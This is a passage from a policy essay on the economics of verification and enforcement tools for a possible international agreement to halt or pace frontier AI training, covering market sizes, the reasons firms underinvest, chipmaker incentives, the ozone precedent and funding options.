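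The violator might not keep up that rate, because a halt would also leave it without public advances to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without following them closely. They learn from American models' outputs and reuse methods that American companies have already tested. A secret project under a halt would have to make its own discoveries with fewer researchers and fewer chips. But the estimate is for companies competing in public, and a government that had already been at the frontier would have less need to copy.

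Many enforcement tools could keep improving without a more capable general model. Kimpson's monitor was trained on less than a day of electrical measurements, and classifiers for satellite images are far smaller than frontier language models. Developers could train such tools well below MIRI's thresholds, using better sensors and more examples of disguised violations. Inspectors could also give a permitted model more time to read each record, or run more copies of it, though extra copies don't help if they all miss the same disguise.

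Permitted models can improve too. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, MIRI's draft would allow up to 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model. That is about 28 hours of training on 1,000 H100s, which could be enough to teach a model a great deal about data-centre records. But a ban on algorithmic research might limit this improvement, because a better method for training inspection models could also help train forbidden systems.

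A pacing agreement would give enforcement more room to keep up. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say any intervention should avoid slowing the spread of existing AI and ideally speed it up. They also recommend developing verification technology faster. Under such an agreement, inspectors could use new commercial products while governments restricted the riskiest research.

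States could also exempt the inspectorate from the cap, so that it always had a more capable model than anyone else. But that model would be an extremely valuable target for theft, and its existence would show that the parties hadn't fully halted. It would be safer to let the inspectorate develop narrow tools freely and require approval for any improvement in its general models. Inspectors would then probably stay competitive at reading images and electrical signals, but could still fall behind at understanding the research of a violator with much better AI.

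## What sellers of enforcement tools could earn

Most companies able to build enforcement tools will want to earn money from them. Revenue is what customers pay for a tool, and profit is what the seller keeps after costs. Neither measures the tool's social value, which includes the benefit to people who never buy it. For example, a company that sells $10 million worth of network taps a year and spends $12 million making them loses $2 million, even if the taps sustain an agreement worth billions to everyone else.

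No AI treaty inspectorate exists yet, so there are no sales figures to use. Revenue estimates have to start from what other inspectorates spend and what customers already pay for similar tools. Where neither provides a price, the calculations use an invented one, so the results are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

### What existing inspectorates spend

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million (about $200 million) to verification for 2026. The three divisions that carry out inspections get €68.6 million of this. Instruments get €25.0 million, information technology €18.2 million and information analysis €14.4 million. These last three items, about a third of the verification budget, are the closest thing to a market for enforcement tools.

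Outside sellers get much less than that, because the three lines also pay for the agency's own staff. Staff costs take 74 per cent of its operating budget, and the same share of these lines would leave only about €15 million for everything else. Instruments probably need more equipment and fewer people than average, but the agency budgets just €18.8 million for equipment and intangible assets such as software across all its work, including nuclear power, medicine and farming. AI has no line of its own, so the money for machine-learning methods comes out of information analysis, which also pays for data collection and expert evaluation.

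Governments seem readiest to leave the new equipment part of the budget to donors. The agency estimated that verification needed €12.1 million of capital investment in 2026, including €8.4 million to manage safeguards equipment over its lifetime. The regular budget provided €1.0 million, all for a nuclear fuel plant in Japan. The agency hoped that voluntary contributions would cover the rest. Member states also refused its secretariat's request for an overall budget increase of 3.8 per cent a year to keep up with prices.

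Members don't always pay what they have agreed to, either. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU complained that €124.2 million in contributions was outstanding, nearly a third of that year's total assessment. If a shortfall like this delayed payments to suppliers, they could lose most of their profit. A supplier that borrows $9 million at 10 per cent to fulfil a $10 million contract, then waits a year to be paid, makes $100,000 instead of $1 million.

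The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a smaller customer, with a budget of about €80 million a year. In a statement to the other members, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India welcomed a budget with no nominal growth but objected that the OPCW planned only 210 inspections under the treaty's industry provisions in 2026, compared with 241 per year before the pandemic. A tight budget might make labour-saving software attractive, but the OPCW would have to pay for the software before it saved any money.

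The organisation that monitors nuclear tests relies more on equipment. CTBTO (2025) gave its total resources as $3.15 billion, of which about 80 per cent went to verification, including $558 million for installing and upgrading monitoring stations. If the total covers all the organisation's work since it began in 1997, the stations have cost an average of about $19 million a year. The IAEA's equipment budget is about $22 million, so a company that won every equipment order from both would take in roughly $40 million a year. That would be good business for a small firm but wouldn't interest a large technology company.

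### What a levy could raise

An AI inspectorate might raise more money from a levy on technology companies' investment. Tom's Hardware, citing a Financial Times count, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres. A 0.1 per cent levy on that sum would raise about $0.7 billion, more than three times what the IAEA spends on verification, and a 1 per cent levy would raise about $7 billion.

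Sellers would receive only part of the money raised by a levy. The IAEA spends about 11 per cent of its operating budget on equipment, intangible assets and contractual services combined. If an AI inspectorate spent the same share, sellers would get about $78 million from the smaller levy and $780 million from the larger one. An AI inspectorate would probably spend a larger share on equipment than the IAEA does, because it would have to measure what chips compute as well as send people to inspect them.

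The levy is only an illustration. No government has agreed to collect one, and all four companies are American. An agreement that halted large training runs could also sharply reduce the companies' investment, and with it the levy's revenue, at the time when inspectors had the most work.

### Tools that already have customers

Companies will go on selling satellite images whether or not there is a treaty. Planet Labs, which runs a large fleet of imaging satellites, reported revenue of $244 million for the year to January 2025, about six times the combined equipment spending of the nuclear and test-ban inspectorates. It also lost $123 million. BlackSky, a smaller competitor, had revenue of $102 million in 2024 and lost $57 million. A company can have plenty of customers for its images and still lose money, partly because it has to pay for satellites before it can sell any images.

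Companies that sell software for combining other people's data can earn more. Palantir, which sells such software to armies, intelligence agencies and companies, took in $2.87 billion in 2024, including $1.57 billion from governments, and made a net profit of about $460 million. Very little of that revenue came from looking for data centres. But the same software could compare customs records with satellite images, so an inspectorate could adapt an existing product instead of paying for a new one.

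Investors, energy traders and equipment suppliers want to know who is building data centres and when they will open, so companies such as SynMax and Cleanview already track construction. To comply with sanctions, banks and exporters need software that traces company ownership. The private equity firm TPG invested $235 million in 2024 in Sayari, which maps ownership and trade from public records and whose customers include American government agencies.

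These customers mostly want information about sites that nobody is hiding. An energy trader cares about a 500 MW data centre in Texas because it will affect the price of electricity, but has no reason to pay for a search of every cold-storage warehouse in another country. Customers like these will therefore pay for the images and much of the software, but somebody else will have to pay for examples of disguised sites and for measuring false alarms.

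Sales of images and analysis to a treaty inspectorate would probably be modest. At the low end, the inspectorate might spend what the IAEA spends on information analysis, about $17 million a year. At the high end, it might buy monthly images of every data centre above 0.1 MW, perhaps 30,000 of them. At $500 an image, that would cost $180 million a year, which is less than Planet's revenue.

Cyber and surveillance companies have much larger markets. CrowdStrike, which sells software for detecting intruders on computer networks, had revenue of $3.95 billion in the year to January 2025 and made a small loss. Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, had revenue of 92.5 billion yuan (about $13 billion) in 2024 and made a profit of about 12 billion yuan. An agreement might lead intelligence agencies to buy more tools for penetrating suspected sites, but they keep such budgets secret,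 so any estimate would be a guess. Companies would sell most of these tools even without an AI agreement.

### What Chinese police contracts did for AI companies

Governments that buy AI to watch people can change what companies invent. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition in China. They combined news data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local purchases of facial recognition rose in the quarter after unrest in the area.

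The economists then used the weather to test whether the technology suppressed protest. Comparing places by how much they bought would be misleading, because the police buy most where they expect the most trouble. The police don't control the weather, though, and protests are more likely when it is good. The economists found that good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

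Finally, they found that after a facial-recognition company won its first government contract, it produced about 49 per cent more software products over two years than before. These companies produced more commercial software as well as more software for governments, and they became more likely to export. Companies without contracts did not seem to lose out. Contract winners may have differed from other companies in ways the data don't capture, but the rise in commercial software is hard to explain if state contracts merely diverted engineers from commercial work.

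This is good evidence that a government can build up an AI industry by being its customer, but much weaker evidence about what a treaty inspectorate could do. Hundreds of local governments bought facial recognition, and a company that lost one contract could bid for the next. An inspectorate would be a single buyer with a fixed budget, so a supplier could invest heavily in a product and then see its only customer choose a rival or cut its order.

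Sellers would also learn less from treaty work. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that companies wrote more commercial software when a contract gave them access to more government data, such as video from street cameras. An AI inspector is supposed to keep no record of what it reads, so its developer can't use a rival state's secrets to improve the next version.

We also can't infer much about deterring a government from the suppression of protest. Police can put cameras on their own streets, but treaty inspectors need the consent of the state they inspect and have to examine evidence it may have forged. And a count of software products doesn't measure profit. SenseTime, one of China's best-known facial-recognition companies, lost about 4.3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of about 3.8 billion.

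### Products that only resemble treaty tools

A second group of tools has commercial customers, but those customers want something different from what a treaty needs. The simplest example is software that locates chips. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built a program that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its replies, and that would also let customers monitor the health of their chips. This is useful to a company that owns thousands of chips and wants to know if one breaks or disappears, but installing the program is optional, so a smuggler can decline.

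An independent seller would have trouble competing with the company that makes the chip. As Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out, Apple puts a security subsystem, the Secure Enclave, in every iPhone. It protects fingerprints and keys, and also helps stop the phone's owner from running unauthorised apps. Customers accept that restriction as part of a phone they want, and Apple doesn't charge for it separately. A chip maker could likewise include location checks in its chips without charging separately for them. Its reward would be permission to sell chips in more countries rather than revenue from the checks.

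If a law or treaty required independent checks, sellers could charge for them. A yearly fee of $10 per chip, small for chips that cost around $30,000 each, would bring in about $200 million if all 20.2 million frontier AI chips were checked. A domestic rule such as the proposed Chip Security Act would cover fewer chips. Checking a quarter of them at the same price would bring in about $50 million, but outside sellers would earn none of it if chip makers did the checking themselves.

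Owners would be much less willing to buy the more powerful kind of chip that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose, which would block forbidden computations and disable itself if anyone tampered with it. The technology has a commercial precedent, since companies have sold tamper-resistant enclosures for processors that handle cryptographic keys for more than twenty years. But banks buy those enclosures to keep thieves out, whereas a data centre would be buying a restriction on its own computing. A fault could also disable a $30,000 chip. Few owners would choose this kind of chip over an ordinary one at the same price.

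Confidential computing is already on the market because cloud customers worry about who can see their data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects it to have many commercial uses in AI. Customers could check which model was answering them, and countries that import AI services could demand proof that a service kept none of their data. Developers could let outside evaluators, who today can usually only ask a model questions, examine its training data, algorithms and weights. Companies might also use one verification system to prove that they complied with corporate standards, national law and an international agreement, which would cut their compliance costs.

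This market is hard to value because cloud companies don't normally report confidential computing separately, and a customer who rents a protected server is mostly paying for the server. In 2021 the consultancy Everest Group prepared a forecast for an industry consortium that promotes the technology. It expected sales to rise from about $2 billion to as much as $54 billion in 2026 if they grew by 90 to 95 per cent a year. In its pessimistic case, sales grew by 40 to 45 per cent a year and reached only $11 billion to $13 billion. The forecast is a poor basis for a revenue estimate because it was prepared on behalf of sellers and its two cases are so far apart.

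Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models and other work of low or medium sensitivity. He warns that its designers didn't build it to resist a great power, and that it might be foolhardy to expect it to hold if the United States or China tried hard to break it. A company that protects customer records from criminals may have no commercial reason to spend several times as much on stopping an intelligence agency. So companies will probably keep improving confidential computing but stop well short of what a treaty between rivals requires.

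AI auditing has a similar problem. The best official figures are in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK, of which 84 specialised in it. It estimated that the 524 firms added about £1 billion of value to the economy, and that this could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if the government and industry removed the obstacles to growth. Assurance here includes advice, training, certification and technical tests, many of them done by people, but not the inspection of a rival state's research records in a sealed room.

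Investors have put money into the software side of this market. Credo AI, which helps companies keep track of their AI systems and the rules that apply to them, raised $21 million in 2024, and its customers include large corporations such as Mastercard. Fortanix, which sells confidential computing and encryption key management, raised $90 million in 2022. Vanta, which sells software that collects evidence for security audits, raised $150 million in July 2025 at a valuation of about $4.2 billion. Investors evidently expect companies to keep paying for proof that they follow rules, but the amounts invested don't measure what these three sellers have earned.

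In all of these businesses, the customer is the company being examined. It chooses the auditor, decides what to show and can switch auditors the next year. It will probably prefer software that is quick, polite and good at explaining how to fix a problem. By contrast, a treaty inspector needs to be hard to deceive and has to give a fixed verdict without explanation. Commercial auditing will help build document readers and test methods that an inspectorate could reuse, but it gives developers little practice against a government that is trying to fool them.

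Demand also depends on who uses the AI. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from an American security think tank, divides the market into businesses, consumers, governments and the developers' own internal use. According to the paper, businesses and governments will probably care more about safety and security than consumers, who often can't judge the risks and don't bear all of them. Internal use may be the hardest for governments to observe. This matters for an agreement to pace automated AI research, because a laboratory that uses its own agents to design its next model has no outside customer who might insist on an audit.

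### Tools with almost no buyer

The remaining tools make sense only if two parties distrust each other deeply and still want to cooperate. They include network taps, shared auditing rooms and AI inspectors that both sides have agreed on. A bank that wants to check its cloud provider doesn't need them, because it can sign a contract and sue if the provider breaks it.

Current spending on this work is hard to find out. Amodo Design, which is testing optical taps, also does other engineering work, so its total sales wouldn't measure demand for verification. Some parts of the system do sell, such as the timestamping devices that stock exchanges buy, but exchanges don't need the filters and splitters that protect rival states from each other.

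Proofs of which model produced a reply come closest to having a market. A business that pays for an expensive model might want to know that its provider hasn't substituted a cheaper one. Although a FlashProve proof takes about 72 times as much computation as the reply, a provider that proved one reply in 10,000 would use less than 1 per cent more computation overall. FlashProve is open-source, so anyone can use the code without buying it, but a company could still earn something from installing and supporting it.

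An agreement would quickly increase demand, because every large data centre would need the equipment. If each group of 300 chips needs one $20,000 tap, covering 20.2 million chips would take about 67,000 taps and cost $1.3 billion. If each of the three clusters in Cankaya's auditing room had sixteen H100s, the chips for one room would cost about $1.5 million. Supplying the chips for one room in each of the 335 to 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 MW would cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion.

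The taps and auditing rooms would cost about $370 million to $670 million a year over five years. Much of this would go to companies that already sell AI chips, since the clusters consist mostly of chips. The companies that designed the treaty-specific parts would share the rest, and competition would push down the price of the taps if the designs were open for all sides to examine. Even if sales of verification equipment were large, its inventors could therefore earn quite small profits.

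AI inspectors would bring in less. If every one of those data centres had one AI inspection a week at $1,000 per inspection, annual sales would be between $17 million and $69 million. Machine time is cheap, so most of the cost would come from choosing the model, labelling the examples and testing whether attacks can break the system. An inspectorate has to pay for that work only once, however many inspections it carries out.

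The table collects these estimates. The treaty sales column shows what an inspectorate, or data-centre owners acting under an agreement, might spend in a year. The confidence ratings refer first to the existing market and then to treaty sales.

| Tool | Main buyers | Commercial use | Sales a year without an agreement | Treaty sales a year | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and trade analysis | Governments, banks, investors | Mapping, sanctions checks, tracking construction | At least hundreds of millions of dollars | $17–180 million | Company accounts, IAEA budget, assumed image price | High; low |
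| Chip location and attestation | Chip owners, export authorities | Finding lost chips, preventing smuggling | $0–50 million if sold separately | About $200 million | Count of chips, assumed fee | Low; low |
| Workload verification | AI companies and their customers | Proving which model answered, protecting data | Almost nothing for taps and auditing rooms; confidential computing sells, but companies don't report it separately | $370–670 million for five years | Published designs, assumed prices | Medium; low |
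| AI inspectors and auditors | Companies facing audits, regulators | Compliance and certification | Probably billions of dollars, mostly for services unlike a treaty inspection | $17–69 million | British government study, investment in start-ups, assumed fee | Medium; very low |
| Cyber and surveillance tools | Governments, companies, police | Network defence, policing | Tens of billions of dollars | Unknown, because the budgets are secret | Company accounts | High; none |

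Excluding the last row, treaty sales total $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion a year. Doubling the assumed prices would double most of that. Even at the assumed prices, the total is probably far more than an inspectorate with a budget like the IAEA's could afford, since the IAEA's entire verification programme costs about $200 million. The smaller levy would just cover the low end of the range, leaving little for staff, and would fall well short of the high end. The larger levy would easily cover the tools, which would take 8 to 15 per cent of it.

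Data-centre owners might be better customers than the inspectorate. David (in Somerville) argues that verification tools would allow data centres to switch back on after an agreement had shut them down. A site that rented out 100,000 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour each would take in about $1.75 billion a year. Its taps, auditing room and location checks would cost around $2.6 million a year at the prices assumed above, or 0.15 per cent of that revenue. Guards, inspectors and repairs would add to the bill, but an owner whose only alternative was to keep the site shut would pay many times as much. That owner would have no reason to buy the equipment the year before the agreement came into force.

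## Why states and companies may invest too little, or in the wrong tools

A company can't support itself by selling network taps until governments sign an agreement, but governments may be waiting for the taps before they sign. William Fithian, one of the Berkeley professors behind the hardwired pause, said in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that he and his colleagues assume each country would want to pause only if it could verify that the other was pausing too. He added that engineers are still developing the tools and will probably need some time to make them reliable.

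*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to displace old ones. If companies started work only when governments signed an agreement, inspectors might not have the products they need for the first few years.

### An investment that no company would make

Suppose a company could develop a verification tool for $200 million. The tool has a 50 per cent chance of working, and there is a 10 per cent chance of an agreement that requires it. If both happen, the company takes in $1 billion. Its expected return is

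0.5 × 0.1 × $1 billion = $50 million,

which is a quarter of what it would spend. The company would break even only if the chance of an agreement were 40 per cent. The sum also leaves out the cost of making the tools and the years of waiting for payment, so the real investment would look worse.

Even 10 per cent may be too high. In June, Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that there was "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement. The United States and China have since started a dialogue, but it doesn't commit them to any limits.

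The company would do better to wait until governments have signed an agreement, and so would any other company facing the same odds. After a signature, it would spend $200 million for a 50 per cent chance of $1 billion, an expected profit of $300 million. The chance of a signature is 10 per cent, so the option to wait is worth about $30 million today, while starting now would lose $150 million on average.

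The public might gain a great deal from the same investment. Suppose an agreement is worth $100 billion to the countries that join it, and a working tool raises the chance of reaching it from 10 to 12 per cent. Developing the tool is then worth 0.5 × 0.02 × $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is five times the cost. But the company can't charge anyone for making the agreement more likely.

### Who pays, and how much

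An agreement also protects countries that paid nothing for the tools behind it. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, describe a similar problem with AI tools that could help detect nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. They think the technology already exists, but that private companies' incentives to apply it to international security are "lacking or absent", because the market underprices the benefit to everyone else. If a $200 million tool would bring ten countries $50 million each, they would gain $500 million together. But a country that paid for the tool alone would lose $150 million, so each would rather let another pay.

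This explanation applies less to the United States and China, since each has enough at stake to benefit even if it paid the full cost. Their difficulty is trust. The United States might pay for an excellent network tap that China won't allow into a data centre because Chinese engineers had no part in designing it.

Buyers could also force the price down after the company has developed its tools. The only buyer might be a treaty's inspectorate, or two governments that jointly decide which equipment to approve. If they offer $300 million for tools that the company had hoped to sell for $1 billion, it will accept as long as the tools cost less than that to make, because it can't recover the $200 million it spent on development. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A company that expects it won't invest if an agreement has only a 50 per cent chance, since a 50 per cent chance of $300 million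 is worth $150 million, less than the cost of development. Defence ministries have some reason not to push prices this low, because they want suppliers to bid for the next contract. A treaty inspectorate might have less reason to hold back, since it might place a large order only once a decade.

Buyers would also struggle to tell good tools from bad ones. They can look at a satellite image, but a vulnerable chip behaves just like a tamper-proof one until someone breaks into it, and an intelligence agency that breaks in will keep quiet. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which grew out of a workshop with security, machine-learning and policy researchers, discusses possible attacks and open research questions for every mechanism it covers, so experts can't yet simply certify a product as safe.

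Suppose a secure device is worth $100 million to an inspectorate, an insecure one is worth nothing, and half the devices on offer are insecure. If the inspectorate can't tell them apart, it should pay no more than $50 million for one. A company that needs $60 million to make a secure device then drops out, while companies that can make an insecure one for $10 million stay in the market.

Governments may not know what specification to ask for. One proposal is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody can combine enough of them for frontier training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, researchers have published no quantitative analysis of which limit would prevent such training and still allow other large-scale computing. Meanwhile, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. If a company built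 speed-limited chips now, they could be obsolete before governments agreed on the limit.

### What AI developers would lose and gain

A halt to training would reduce AI developers' future revenue, but it would also save them the cost of training the next model. Suppose a leading company takes in $50 billion a year, spends $30 billion on running its models and $25 billion on developing new ones, and so loses $5 billion. If a halt cut its revenue to $40 billion, its running costs to $24 billion and its development costs to $5 billion, it would make a profit of $11 billion.

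These invented figures assume that rivals can't catch up, and a ban on large training runs would help prevent them from doing so. In Mint, the Berkeley professors warned that the developers of existing frontier models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulation stopped them from exploiting their position.

A halt would end a third-place company's chance to overtake the leaders, so that company has more reason to oppose one. Even the leaders may not want a halt yet, because none of them will want to hold back first. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to dominate the market before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

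Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, found that companies that have accepted restrictive regimes usually did so for commercial reasons. Wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council sells for more, and some large retailers refuse to stock uncertified wood. American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. The Kimberley Process, which keeps diamonds that finance wars out of the trade, benefits diamond companies because governments supply customs checks that the industry couldn't run itself.

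AI developers would have a similar reason to accept inspections if governments bought only from companies that accepted them. But this incentive would begin only after governments had set the rule, so it wouldn't fund tools beforehand. Vaynman and Volpe also propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would impose stricter rules on outsiders, mainly to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They acknowledge that such governance can entrench industry leaders and make it harder for new companies to enter.

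The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that the proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace the frontier" may be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation. It also raises the question of whether American antitrust law would allow the largest companies to restrict production together. Amodei's plan includes evaluators who work inside AI companies and common standards from an industry body. These might improve safety, but companies that design their own inspections will probably prefer evaluators who get on well with their engineers over devices that a hostile government could trust.

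*The Closing Window* lists the influence of AI companies as one way governments could lose the option to restrain AI. It rates this influence as reversible, but the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to undo.

### Chipmakers and inference-only chips

Chipmakers could lose much more from sales bans than they could earn from verification equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that a new American policy would let Chinese customers buy nearly a million of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's own factories would probably make in the year. At $30,000 each, the H200s would cost almost $30 billion, roughly 30 to 50 times the estimated yearly treaty sales of all tools outside cyber and surveillance combined. A chipmaker that expects an agreement to shrink its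 market has good reason to argue that verification won't work.

Inference-only chips could be a better business, because customers want cheap inference with or without an agreement. In 2016 Google announced the TPU, its own chip for running neural networks, which did 30 times as much work per watt as the graphics chips (GPUs) of the time. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that venture investors then put $1.5 billion into 45 chip start-ups over 18 months, and later about $3 billion a year into more than 100, and that Amazon and Alibaba began making their own inference chips.

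Yuan and Long (2026) point out in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that a language model needs a lot of memory but little arithmetic to produce text. A GPU uses less than 10 per cent of its arithmetic capacity for this work, and customers who need more memory have to buy more arithmetic capacity with it. A chip with more memory and less arithmetic capacity should produce text more cheaply, but would probably be worse at training.

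Some chips sold for inference are also useful for training. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reported that Nvidia's H20, which American rules then allowed the company to sell to China, was 20 per cent faster at inference than the banned H100. It argued that inference had become central to training and to improving models already in use. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* likewise called the chip a significant gap in the export rules. An agreement would need chips that can't practically perform the operations training requires, but most customers only care that inference is fast and cheap. Cheap inference could even be a problem under a pacing agreement, because automated researchers run on it.

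Chips with one model's weights built into the circuits already exist, but they lose their value when customers move to a newer model. Suppose a chip costs $500 million to design and saves $50 million a month compared with ordinary chips. If customers switch models after six months, the company loses $200 million. If a pause keeps the model in use for three years, the company gains $1.3 billion. Companies that had invested in these chips would want the pause to continue, so they could be useful allies to an existing agreement. But few would risk the $500 million before an agreement was in place.

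### States that prefer their lead

A leading state may not want verification at all, because it would have to open its own data centres and might lose some of its advantage. President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down and still stay ahead. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese competitors, who also depend on American advances to keep up. Limits on American companies' compute, or on automated research, would therefore shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Any revenue American companies lost wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones. If this is right, the United States could slow down for a while without an agreement. That makes restraint more likely, but it also gives Washington less reason to pay for tools to check on Beijing.

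### Did profitable substitutes save the ozone layer?

If companies can profit from compliant products, they might support an agreement instead of fighting it. The best-known precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont, the largest producer, helped shape the treaty in its own interest. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international limits offered DuPont and a few other companies a new and more profitable market for substitutes. But the paper also gives weight to the political shock of the ozone hole's discovery and to the threat of domestic regulation.

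Scholars and campaigners disagree about how much power the chemical industry had over ozone policy. *Du Pont*, a campaign document, claims that chemical companies had always planned to dominate the market for substitutes once regulation arrived. Falkner (2005) examines whether corporate influence was that pervasive. Another reading gives more credit to public pressure and stresses that the industry disputed the science until a global ban looked imminent. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* points to a 1977 American law that pushed the government to act on ozone while the science was still uncertain.

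The threat of regulation seems to have made CFC substitutes worth developing, and the substitutes then made stricter limits easier to accept. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. It didn't announce that it would phase out CFCs until March 1988, six months after governments had signed the protocol and after what INSEAD (2026) describes as nearly two decades of wavering. In the investment example, the threat of regulation corresponds to a higher chance of an agreement.

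The comparison with CFCs also makes AI look somewhat easier to limit than it is. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI depend on frontier models for nearly all of theirs. Substitute gases keep food just as cold, but inference-only chips can't provide the new capabilities that AI companies hope to sell. No government expected CFCs to give it a military advantage. Even under the ozone treaty, governments had much less success with methyl bromide, a pesticide, so the treaty probably worked best where replacing a chemical was cheap.

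### When harmful tools pay too well

Surveillance and hacking tools can make money even if no treaty is signed, so they offer higher expected returns. If a company spends $200 million on a tool that has a 50 per cent chance of working and would bring in $1 billion if it did, its expected return is $500 million, ten times what the verification company could expect. Investors and engineers will tend to choose the better-paid work.

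A program that breaks into a hidden data centre could help with enforcement by proving that the site exists, but it can also steal the models there or disable the machines. A state that finds such a program in its network can't easily tell whether its rival was checking compliance or preparing an attack.

Surveillance can also deter whistleblowers, and the price of a surveillance system doesn't include this loss. Suppose a hidden site has 50 technicians, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 92 per cent. If the government's close monitoring of their phones and movements cuts each technician's chance of reporting to 0.5 per cent, the overall chance falls to 22 per cent.

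Siegmann (2023), in *Economics and AI Risk*, notes that AI surveillance can make governments a threat to their own people, and that AI is easier to copy and share than nuclear technology or biotechnology. She leaves open whether AI's mix of helpful and harmful uses creates a separate market failure. Enforcement tools could also concentrate power at home, because a government that can refuse chip licences to foreign violators might also refuse them to a newspaper or an opposition party.

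### Would a rival cheat whatever the tools?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that no tool could make an agreement with China work. In their view, China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because slowing everyone else would help it catch up. They expect the Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies break a treaty that American law would force American companies to obey. They also consider verification nearly impossible, since one model can do both harmless and harmful work without any change that an inspector could see. They want the United States to deny China chips, software and expertise, and to develop AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's hold over key supplies could last five to ten years.

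If Dodge and Hochberg are right that China would cheat whatever the tools, money for mutual verification is wasted. But China would do so only if the gain exceeded any likely penalty, or if it believed that nobody would respond. Vaynman and Volpe think an agreement is possible only if a secret lead would be short and wouldn't bring a large advantage. They expect this to be true of AI, because they think the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time. If a sudden and decisive breakthrough is more likely, Dodge and Hochberg have the stronger case.

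The two sceptics also cite the Treaty of Versailles. Germany violated it, and the other powers knew but lacked the will to act. This is a good reason to doubt that governments will respond to violations, but it doesn't show that inspectors can't detect them. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* makes a similar argument about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five states had nuclear weapons when the treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. The article attributes other states' restraint mostly to American promises of protection.

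Nobody knows how many states would have built nuclear weapons without the treaty, so it is unclear whether four new nuclear states in more than fifty years is a good record. Vaynman and Volpe point out that Iran found it harder to hide its nuclear work because it had already accepted safeguards.

A secret training run beyond the frontier would also use a large share of China's chips, at least for now. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. China also may not want a slowdown. Its government has called for international cooperation on AI, but the Chinese experts at the Hong Kong forum in December argued against slowing development.

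Even the policy that Dodge and Hochberg prefer would need some of the same tools. They complain that buyers get around current export controls. Singapore has charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations have sought access to restricted chips through cloud companies. (An AI model, Claude, largely wrote the part of their article that lists these cases.) To prevent this, a government would need chip-location checks, better analysis of trade records and stricter identity checks on cloud customers. It wouldn't need an auditing room or an AI inspector that Beijing could trust, so those tools would remain the hardest to fund.

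A less hostile sceptic might put the chance of an agreement at 1 per cent instead of 10. The $200 million tool would still be worth developing if an agreement that depended on it were worth more than $40 billion to the public. Dodge and Hochberg would presumably answer that such an agreement would be worth less than nothing, because the United States would comply and China wouldn't. Better tools could change that judgement only if they exposed Chinese cheating early enough for the United States to respond.

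## Policies that would make the useful tools more likely

In the example used earlier, a company that spends $200 million on a verification tool before governments have signed an agreement would lose $150 million on average. A government could cover that loss by paying for research in advance (push funding) or by promising to pay for a tool that works (pull funding). It could also pass laws requiring companies to buy similar tools for other reasons. Each approach addresses a different cause of underinvestment, so the best choice depends on the tool.

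### Paying for research in advance

The most detailed plan for push funding is the Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It proposes an AI Verification Consortium of government, AI companies and philanthropists, which would decide what inspectors need to verify and by when, give grants to technical teams, and run competitions. Barely 50 people worldwide work on AI verification, by an optimistic count cited in the paper, and no organisation is responsible for having the tools ready.

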